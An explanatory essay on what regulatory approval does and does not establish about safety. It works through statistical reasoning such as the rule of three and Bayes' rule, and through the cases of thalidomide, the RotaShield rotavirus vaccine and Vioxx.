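# Does approval show that a product is safe, or only that no harm has been found yet?

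## What an approval says about a product

An approval is a decision by an authorised body, public or inside a company, to allow a product's release for a stated use. Drug regulators make such decisions about medicines and vaccines, transport authorities about driverless cars, and AI companies about their own models. Each decision rests on the evidence available when it is made. A product's use in tests is nearly always tiny compared with its use after approval.

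The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guideline *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), agreed between regulators and industry in the United States, Europe and Japan, says that a drug qualifies for approval when its benefits and risks are in satisfactory balance under the conditions on its label. The agency judges that balance on what it knows at the time, and its knowledge can change quickly once many more patients take the drug in settings unlike the trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) adds that regulators know far less about a new drug's risks than about its efficacy, because some harms are too rare to appear in a trial, some take longer to develop than the trial lasts, and some affect patients who are sicker than the volunteers or take other medicines.

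In product approval, "safe" means that the risks are acceptable for the stated use, not that there are none. A cancer drug that makes most patients ill can be safe in this sense, while a headache pill with a much smaller risk may not be. The FDA applies the same idea to medical devices, whose probable benefits have to outweigh their probable risks.

Under section 355(d) of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through the FDA, must refuse a drug application that lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. The Secretary must also refuse if the results show that the drug is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe for use under such conditions", meaning the conditions on the proposed label. Another ground for refusal is "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". The FDA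 can therefore refuse a drug because a trial found serious harm or because nobody ran the trials needed to show whether it is safe.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Thalidomide was held up in the United States because evidence was missing, not because harm had been proven. The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented the drug in 1954 and sold it over the counter as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Grünenthal licensed it to the American firm Richardson-Merrell, which applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had been at the agency for about a month.

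The law then in force dated from 1938 and gave the agency 60 days to object to a drug. If it did not object, the drug went on the market by default, which Kelsey recalled happening at least once, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A request for more information could restart the 60-day period, and WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that Kelsey restarted it several times.

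Kelsey distrusted the thalidomide file because it was "just too positive", as she recalled in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. It contained few physicians' reports, and most were testimonials. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) points out that Kelsey worked in a team, which found serious deficiencies in the data, while the company had five tons of the drug waiting in American warehouses. Then, in December 1960, a British journal carried reports of peripheral neuritis, a painful inflammation of the nerves, in people who took thalidomide, which gave the reviewers a specific question to press.

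Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says Kelsey could refuse the drug only by proving it unsafe, while WTOP says the company had to show it was safe. WTOP's account is closer to the text of the 1938 act, which already listed insufficient information as a ground for refusal. The company therefore had the burden of proof on paper, but in practice the agency had to act within 60 days or the drug went through by default.

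In 1960, neither Kelsey nor the American company knew that thalidomide injured unborn children. That evidence came from Europe while the application was still open. WETA reports more than 2,500 German babies with severe birth defects and 17 cases in the United States. News reports made Kelsey's role public in July 1962. According to the FDA's chronology, the tragedy helped revive a stalled reform bill, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which became law on 10 October 1962.

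In the amendments, the U.S. Congress inserted the words "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition of a new drug, so companies now also had to show that a drug worked. Congress also required the agency to issue an order approving a drug, where previously an application could take effect if the agency did not respond. Under the transitional clauses, which the FDA reproduces, applications that had become "effective" under the old law were deemed "approved".

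Kelsey and her colleagues withheld approval because the application contained too little evidence of safety, not because their review had found the danger.

### Three meanings of "no evidence of harm"

People say there is "no evidence of harm" from a product in three different situations: nobody has looked for the harm, someone has looked in a way that would probably have missed it, or someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. For birth defects, the American file on thalidomide was close to the first situation, because a doctor's testimonial for a sleeping pill cannot reveal an injury that appears only at birth, months later.

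Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the difference. Let P be the probability, before the test, that a product is dangerous. Let d be the test's detection power, meaning the probability that it would reveal the danger if the danger existed. Assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the product is dangerous is

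P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)].

If 100 of 1,000 products are dangerous, P is 10%. A test with 80% power catches 80 of the dangerous products and passes the other 20 along with the 900 harmless ones, so about 2.2% of the 920 products that pass are dangerous. A test with 5% power catches only five, so about 9.5% of the 995 products that pass are dangerous. Passing either test leads to the same report ("no harm found"), but passing the weaker one lowers the probability that a product is dangerous by only about half a percentage point.

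Running more weak tests is a slow way to make up for their low power. About 31 tests with 5% power are needed to match one test with 80% power, and only if each has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the tests all tend to miss the same faults, running 31 of them detects little more than running one.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If half of all products of some kind are dangerous, a product that passes the strong test still has about a 17% probability of being dangerous, which is higher than for an untested product in the first example. This makes the method hard to apply, because regulators seldom know the starting probability, P, and often have only a rough idea of the detection power, d. But d is easy to calculate for one common kind of evidence, a count of people who used the product and had no problems.

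### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. The chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero apply the rule to series of more than 30 patients.

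If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a given harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that harm is 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, a trial of that size would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one case. The result does not rule out lower rates, at which the drug can still injure a great many people once millions take it.

| People tested, no harm seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases per million users at that bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
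|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 7,000 | about 1 in 2,300 | about 430 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% |

The top two rows match real practice. *Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995), an international guideline, covers drugs that people take for months or years for conditions that are not life-threatening. It anticipates about 1,500 people in all, including 100 who take the drug for at least a year. It states the 3% conclusion for the one-year group and says trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, so regulators knew when they chose these numbers that trials would miss some harms.

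The antibiotic trovafloxacin illustrates the 7,000 row. None of the 7,000 patients in its trials had serious liver problems, and the FDA approved it in December 1997. Within seven months, according to the Institute of Medicine, the agency had more than 100 reports of liver toxicity, and some of the patients needed transplants or died. The FDA then restricted the drug to hospital patients with life- or limb-threatening illness. Even careful trials could have missed the danger. If, for illustration, severe liver injury affected 1 patient in 10,000, there would be an even chance of seeing no cases among 7,000 patients.

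The rule depends on three assumptions, and each can fail without any sign in the data.

- **Independence.** Each trial has to be a separate chance for the harm to occur. A thousand doses given to ten people are not a thousand trials if the harm depends on something in the person, such as a gene.
- **The same conditions in use as in the test.** The FDA's planning guideline asks companies to say which groups they have not studied, and lists children, the elderly, pregnant women and people with liver or kidney disease among those to consider. For a group that was absent from the trial, n is zero and the rule gives no bound. A one-year trial is equally silent about the tenth year.
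- **A harm that someone would notice.** Routine monitoring tends to underestimate some effects or miss them entirely, according to FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), which gives changes in mood, cognition and sexual function as examples. Sudden death in heart patients has the opposite problem: everyone notices the death, but without a control group nobody can tell whether the drug raised the number. If doctors recognise only half the cases, the bound doubles, to 6/n.

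Statisticians also object to using the rule to guide decisions, because it gives an upper limit that people read as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. Under the rule, the rate of serious reactions could be as high as 1.8%. But the older agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients. After seeing the same 167 results, a doctor who expected the two agents to be roughly similar would put the 95% upper bound at 0.11% and the average estimate at 0.022%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, where n is the number of people observed. For 3,000 people, that is 1 in 7,500.

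These corrections are fair when the new product resembles the old one. With a novel product, that resemblance is in doubt, and a reassuring assumption made at the start can be mistaken for a finding at the end. Someone who judged thalidomide in 1960 by other sedatives and by its wide sale in Germany would have started with a low estimate of the probability of harm, and the sparse data in its application would not have raised that estimate.

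### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can hurt people by approving a harmful product or by refusing a useful one. According to the Institute of Medicine, leaving a drug on sale when it does more harm than good threatens the public, and so does limiting access to a drug whose benefits outweigh its harms. The first error is usually easier to see because injured patients appear in reports and lawsuits, while patients whom a refused drug would have saved mostly cannot be told apart from those who would have died anyway. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter standard means approving fewer harmful products but refusing more useful ones. Reducing both errors requires better evidence.

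The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that science alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier choices, such as where to set the level of statistical significance or how to classify a borderline tissue sample. In her account, the consequences of error bear on these choices too, and the choices shape the evidence before any regulator sees it.

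In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is somewhat persuasive as an account of research, but a regulator can't do the same, because whether to approve a product is the very decision that Jeffrey's scientists leave to others.

Whether approval makes sense depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as the earlier figures show. If approving a dangerous product is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless and useful one, approval makes sense only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 21, about 4.8%. A product at 2.2% after the strong test qualifies, but one at 9.5% after the weak test does not. If the disease is fatal and has no other treatment, approving a dangerous drug might be only five times as bad as withholding a good one. The threshold then rises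 to 1 in 6, and both products qualify. An untested product would also qualify, which suggests that the calculation is incomplete. It omits the option Kelsey chose, which was to wait and ask for more evidence.

Under its premarketing guidance, the FDA accepts less uncertainty about a product's risks when the product has fewer demonstrated benefits. Drugs for life-threatening diseases usually have smaller safety databases at approval, while a larger one may be appropriate for a vaccine or another product meant for healthy people.

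An estimate that is cautious for one purpose can be reckless for another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-alarm rate is set cautiously, at the rule of three's upper bound, she has a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With their own best estimate of the rate, the chance is 5.3%. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the whole range of uncertainty, without adjusting any of the inputs towards caution.

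### A finding of safety, or a record of harm not found

There is a good case that approval is a positive finding of safety, not just an absence of complaints. Under the statute, one ground for refusing a drug is that the tests fail to show it is safe for its labelled use, so a regulator who approves the drug has found that the tests do show this. Companies have to supply that evidence, and reviewers can ask for more. A well-run trial of 1,500 people will almost certainly detect a harm that affects 1 patient in 50, provided the harm appears during the trial and someone is looking for it, so approval is real evidence about harms of that kind.

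The FDA expects that even a rigorously tested product will show some of its risks only after approval, once tens of thousands or millions of people use it, and the later record of approved drugs supports this. Sceptics therefore take "safe" in an approval letter to mean that the product's benefit seemed worth the harms found so far, without ruling out others.

Approval is evidence about the harms that the tests had a good chance of catching, in the kinds of people and over the periods they covered. For harms that are rarer or slower to appear, or that affect people outside the trials, it shows little more than that no harm has been found yet. Calling a product "safe" makes it easy to mistakenly extend confidence about the first group of harms to the second.

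A finding that a drug is safe is provisional under U.S. law. Section 355(e) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code provides for withdrawal of approval when later experience shows that a drug is unsafe, or when new evidence, weighed together with the old, means that the drug "is not shown to be safe". A drug can therefore lose its approval even if no one has proved that it does harm.

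## A rotavirus vaccine withdrawn a year after approval

RotaShield was the first approved vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA approved it on 31 August 1998. Its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it in October 1999 because it could cause intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. Without treatment, the trapped bowel can die, which can be fatal.

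Rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40, according to *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999) by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Worldwide it killed about 600,000 a year. In trials, RotaShield, a live oral vaccine given to infants in three doses, had prevented almost all hospital admissions for the disease.

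### Five cases against one

In the trials before approval, intussusception developed in five of the 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or a closely related vaccine (5.0 per 10,000) and one of the 4,633 who received a placebo (2.2 per 10,000). In *Rotavirus Vaccine for the Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Children* (1999), the CDC's vaccine advisers concluded that the link appeared to be "temporal rather than causal". They noted that the difference was not statistically significant and that the rate in vaccinated infants was similar to the rate in comparison populations. They also noted that only two of the five sick infants had received the version that the FDA approved.

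Chance was a reasonable explanation for why five of the six cases were in vaccinated infants. The vaccine groups were more than twice the size of the placebo groups, so even if the vaccine had no effect, about four of the six cases would be expected among vaccinated infants, and five or more would occur among them about 39% of the time. However, three of the five had fallen ill about a week after a dose, which suggested that the vaccine might be responsible.

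The trials were too small to show whether the vaccine caused intussusception. If a vaccine causes one extra case in every 10,000 infants, the chance that a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants contains no extra case is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Only about 7,000 infants had received the approved vaccine at full dose, which raises the chance to about 50%. Nobody could have identified an extra case anyway, because intussusception also occurs in unvaccinated babies. The rate in New York before the vaccine was about 51 per 100,000 a year, so about five cases would be expected among 10,000 unvaccinated infants followed for a year. The rule of three can't be used here because it applies only when no cases are observed.

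Regulators took the possibility seriously. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible adverse reaction, and the CDC's advisers asked for post-approval surveillance. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the national system for reporting vaccine injuries also gained a search term for intussusception.

### Fifteen reports and a case-control study

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and families. By 7 July 1999 it held 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Eight of the infants needed surgery to free the bowel, and one had 18 centimetres of it removed. All 15 recovered.

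Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and at the New York rate, 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated in that period, fewer than expected, but doctors report only some of the illnesses they see. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22, well above the expected range. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, which was suspicious, though doctors may also be more likely to report an illness when the vaccination is recent.

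The CDC therefore turned to two places where researchers could look for every case. At Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50, because only one infant had fallen ill in that week. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three infants. None of the three sources was conclusive, but they agreed, and the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. In July the CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November, and Wyeth stopped distribution.

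Stronger evidence came from a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have an illness with those of similar people who do not. This design suits rare harms because researchers don't have to follow a huge number of healthy infants to find a few sick ones. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 matched controls. Of the sick infants, 17.2% had received RotaShield, against 12.8% of the controls. The gap is modest because the vaccine did not cause most of the cases. Between 3 and 14 days after a first dose, the odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high (confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9).

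Murphy and colleagues estimated that a national programme would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar and colleagues, 2003) gives a lower estimate of one in 12,000, and later papers often use a round figure of one in 10,000.

### Trials built around one harm

When Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not share the problem. In *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for Merck, describe how the company designed a trial to test this.

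They began with the expected number of cases. For planning, they assumed that each infant would spend 102 days in the periods of interest after the three doses, and that intussusception would strike 50 infants per 100,000 a year. With 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, this gives about eight cases if the vaccine is harmless. To pass, the vaccine had to meet two conditions:

- **During the trial**, the number of cases in vaccinated infants must never become significantly higher than the number in the placebo group. An independent board checked after every confirmed case, using one limit for the 42 days after a dose and another for the first seven.
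- **At the end**, the 95% interval for the relative risk over 42 days must not extend above 10. With eight cases in all, a split of four and four was the worst result that would pass.

If the results after 60,000 infants did not meet the second condition, Merck would enrol 10,000 more, and could repeat this up to a total of 100,000.

The design also made cases easier to find and interpret. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, when natural intussusception is uncommon, so extra cases would stand out. Staff contacted each family on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose, and a committee that did not know who had received the vaccine reviewed every possible case. In computer simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered a warning 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which CDC estimate the team used.

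Merck did have to enroll the extra 10,000 infants. In *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006) reported six cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Over a full year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

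*Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios et al., 2006) reports a trial of similar size for GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine, Rotarix, which followed 63,225 infants in Finland and 11 Latin American countries. Six of the 31,673 vaccinated infants had intussusception within 31 days of a dose, compared with seven of the 31,552 given a placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.91 fewer cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants to 2.18 more.

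These intervals are wider than the phrase "no increased risk" suggests. The Rotarix result rules out an excess above roughly one case in 4,600 infants, about the highest estimate for RotaShield, but it doesn't rule out an excess of one in 10,000. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative judged that both trials had enough power to detect a risk like RotaShield's. The simulations support this for RotaTeq, but the power depended heavily on when the extra cases occurred. RotaShield's were concentrated in the first two weeks after a dose, when so few cases occur naturally that a handful of extra ones would stand out. The same number spread evenly over six weeks would have been much harder to detect.

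### The smaller risk that remained

The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008, and regulators asked for further studies of RotaTeq after approval. Two studies, with about 134,000 infants in total, were under way by 2008, and Heyse and colleagues wrote that the early data confirmed the lack of any association with intussusception. Larger studies later found an association. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, which covered about 508,000 first doses of RotaTeq, estimated in its main analysis that there were 1.1 excess cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.7. At that rate, the 134,000 infants in the two earlier studies would have had one or two extra cases.

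*Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* reports six cases within a week of a Rotarix dose, when researchers expected 0.72. The estimated excess was 5.3 per 100,000 infants, about half the usual figure for RotaShield. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and studies can easily disagree about an effect this small. The same study found no significant excess after 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq, with eight cases against 7.11 expected.

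The table gives the chance that a group of vaccinated infants contains no extra case. The larger group is about the size of the vaccine group in the RotaTeq trial.

| Excess risk | No extra case among 10,000 infants | No extra case among 34,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,670 (RotaShield, high estimate) | 12% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 12,000 (RotaShield, low estimate) | 43% | 6% |
| 5.3 in 100,000 (Rotarix, US estimate) | 59% | 16% |
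| 1.1 in 100,000 (RotaTeq, US estimate) | 90% | 69% |

A trial can rule out a specific harm above a stated rate, as these two did. But Heyse and colleagues stress that a single study can never prove the absence of risk. Merck's researchers already knew which harm to look for, so they could define a case precisely, choose the right weeks to watch and tell parents which symptoms to report.

The same trial is weaker evidence about harms that nobody named. If none of the 34,035 vaccinated infants developed some distinctive illness, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 11,000, provided the rule's assumptions held. The trial could also have missed a small rise in a common illness, such as ear infections.

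The same limit applies to surveillance after approval. The CDC analysed the VAERS reports on RotaShield early because the trials had already raised a suspicion of harm. The system found the harm in less than a year, and *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk* (Schwartz, 2012) notes that people often cite the case as evidence that American vaccine monitoring works. But a harm that nobody suspected, with 11 reports when about 15 were expected by chance, might have gone unexamined for much longer.

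### The cost of withdrawal

The strongest criticism of the withdrawal concerns children outside the United States. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, point out that rotavirus was killing about 500,000 young children a year in Africa and Asia, and that an American decision about a rare harm set back efforts to protect them. When the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation, they wrote that the decision might not apply where the disease was a heavier burden. New vaccines took eight years to arrive, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*.

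Even in the United States, the decision was closer than the withdrawal suggests. In *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*, a committee of the National Academies worked through the choice as an illustration, using mostly data from the time. It estimated about 15 deaths a year in the United States with RotaShield on the market (range 6.5 to 24), roughly ten from rotavirus and five or six from intussusception caused by the vaccine. Without the vaccine, it estimated 30 deaths (range 20 to 40), all from rotavirus. The ranges overlap, but the central estimate is lower with the vaccine. However, the vaccine would have caused about 420 bowel obstructions a year in babies who had been healthy.

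Withholding a beneficial vaccine leaves fewer visible victims than approving a harmful one. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, a later modelling study, notes that people may judge a death caused by an intervention more harshly than one caused by a failure to intervene. After RotaShield was withdrawn, some ethicists argued that causing a death and failing to prevent one are equally blameworthy.

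In a poor country the balance favors the vaccine much more strongly. Suppose that rotavirus kills one child in 500, that a vaccine prevents 38% of those deaths, and that it causes intussusception in one infant in 7,000, all of whom die because no surgeon is available. Among a million vaccinated children, the vaccine would prevent 760 deaths and cause about 143. The 38% is the reduction that *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* predicts for vaccination on the routine schedule across 135 low- and middle-income countries. In 1999 nobody had such a reliable figure. Parashar and colleagues list the shortage of efficacy data from developing countries, along with political and ethical considerations, among the reasons why RotaShield had poor prospects there. The withdrawal therefore can't be blamed for all 500,000 deaths a year, but some of those children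 would probably have lived if the vaccine had stayed in use.

The balance of benefit and harm varies so much from place to place that a vaccine can be safe in one country and not in another, even when it does the same harm in both. The harm can differ too. MDedge's *New rotavirus vaccine raises intussusception risk* reports roughly one extra case of intussusception per 68,000 infants vaccinated with Rotarix in Brazil, while a later African study found no increase.

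India instead licensed its own vaccine, Rotavac, in January 2014 after trials too small to assess the risk of intussusception. Researchers monitored for it during the rollout in three states and found no increased risk, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. At the time, India had about a fifth of the world's 215,000 annual rotavirus deaths in children under five, so waiting for a trial of 60,000 infants would have meant many more deaths.

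## Vioxx and the record of drugs after approval

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. The FDA approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it, because a trial had found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

This harm was much more common than RotaShield's. In that trial, for every 139 patients who took the drug for a year, about one extra patient had a heart attack, a stroke or another illness caused by a blood clot. But heart attacks are common in people who take no painkillers, so no single case gave reason to suspect the drug. In 2000, researchers saw a difference between groups of patients, and they disagreed for four years about its cause.

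### A difference with two explanations

The difference first appeared in the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000). Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems of the upper gut affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

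Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 makes blood platelets less likely to clump together. Rofecoxib acted mainly on COX-2, so it did not reduce clumping in this way. The investigators had foreseen that patients on naproxen might have fewer clots, and independent committees reviewed such events for a later pooled analysis, but the design of VIGOR did not include a separate analysis of them. In their paper, the investigators described the difference as a reduction in heart attacks among patients who took naproxen.

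The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that had published the trial, wrote in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the trial's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. Defenders of Merck replied that the cases came after the cut-off date for the analysis. In a response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, they pointed out that the company had presented the later data at a public FDA hearing in February 2001.

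Including the three cases raises the count from 17 against 4 to 20 against 4, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. The omission was serious, but it did not hide the difference, because 17 against 4 is already too uneven to put down to chance. It had more effect on the paper's reassuring claim that the difference was not significant among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin. The count in that group rises from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. Even then, the interval for the relative risk, from 0.91 to 12.78, just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

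VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it. Naproxen alone could explain the fivefold difference only if it prevented 80% of heart attacks. A later pooled analysis of 11 observational studies estimated a 14% reduction, with a confidence interval from 1% to 25%. If that estimate is right, patients on rofecoxib in VIGOR had about 4.3 times as many heart attacks as they would have had on neither drug. The pooled estimate was not available in 2000, but there was no good evidence at the time for an 80% reduction.

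### The trial that ended sales

Merck was also testing whether rofecoxib could prevent polyps in the large bowel, some of which turn into cancer. In this trial, APPROVe, 1,287 patients received 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 received a placebo, for up to three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the trial in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Committees that did not know which patients had taken rofecoxib reviewed every possible clot.

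They confirmed clots in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 cases per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient followed for one year. The relative risk was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial ended about two months early on the advice of the outside safety board and the steering committee, the same day Merck withdrew the drug.

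Merck said that patients who had taken Vioxx (rofecoxib) for less than 18 months showed no signs of heart problems. The counts were close in the first 18 months, at 22 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, and afterwards they were 24 and 6. But Bresalier and colleagues chose this split only after seeing the data, and the confidence interval for the first period ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so it did not rule out a doubling of risk. Most of the later gap came from a fall in the placebo group's rate, from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years, while the rate on rofecoxib rose from 1.33 to 1.71. It is hard to see how a delayed effect of rofecoxib could lower the rate on placebo.

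Other effects appeared early. Blood pressure was higher in the rofecoxib group within four weeks. Rates of heart failure and related conditions began to differ between the groups at about five months, and by the end of the trial there had been 17 cases in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the comparison group.

The first analysis counted clots only during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) also followed patients after they had stopped treatment, and counted 59 cases in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. It found that the relative risk did not change much over time, which weakens the claim that the first 18 months of use were safe.

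### What the earlier trials already showed

Five weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib), researchers published a pooled analysis of 18 earlier trials in patients with arthritis or back pain. By the end of 2000, those trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reports the researchers' conclusion that this evidence should have led Merck to withdraw the drug several years earlier.

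The analysis was less decisive about the naproxen explanation. The relative risk of heart attack was 2.93 in trials that compared rofecoxib with naproxen and 1.04 in trials that compared it with placebo. But the placebo trials were short and had few heart attacks, so the confidence interval for the 1.04 ran from 0.34 to 3.12, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two results. The placebo result was therefore consistent with the naproxen explanation but only weak evidence for it.

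Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues later avoided the problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. They had individual patient data from 30 trials. Ross told MDedge that the data had "only now become available through litigation". HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that 21 of the trials were complete by December 2000. In those trials, the rate of clots or death was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo.

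Merck replied that the analysis used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions. Everyone who wrote it was or had been a consultant to people suing the company. That is a good reason to check their choices, but the pooled results also fit with those of APPROVe, a trial Merck had paid for.

Estimates of the number of people harmed are much less certain. David Graham, a drug-safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Such totals apply a risk found in studies to everyone who took the drug. At the rate in APPROVe, a million patient-years of use would cause about 7,200 extra clots, with a confidence interval of 1,900 to 12,500. If Merck was right about the first 18 months, most short-term users would add little to the total.

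### Which events counted

The endpoint of a pooled analysis, meaning the outcome it compared, partly determined whether the analysis found harm. Merck's researchers had combined heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths into one endpoint. According to Bresalier and colleagues, one such analysis covered more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials and found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen.

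A combined endpoint gives researchers more events to compare but can dilute an effect limited to one type of event. In the 18-trial analysis, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes and 1.55 for serious cardiovascular events taken together. The relative risk of heart attack was also higher in trials where an external committee checked the cases (3.88) than in the rest (0.79).

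The period over which events were counted mattered most in two trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) draws on company documents that Kronmal had seen while working for a plaintiff's lawyer. In April 2001 a Merck statistician compared deaths by intention to treat, which counts patients in their assigned group even after they stop taking the drug. There were 34 deaths in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group.

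Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a count of 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, which apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. If the drug had no effect on mortality, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 would occur about once in 10 times, while one at least as uneven as the earlier 34 to 12 would occur only about once in 600. Both counts total 46 deaths, even though the second apparently left some out, because the two methods also followed patients for different periods.

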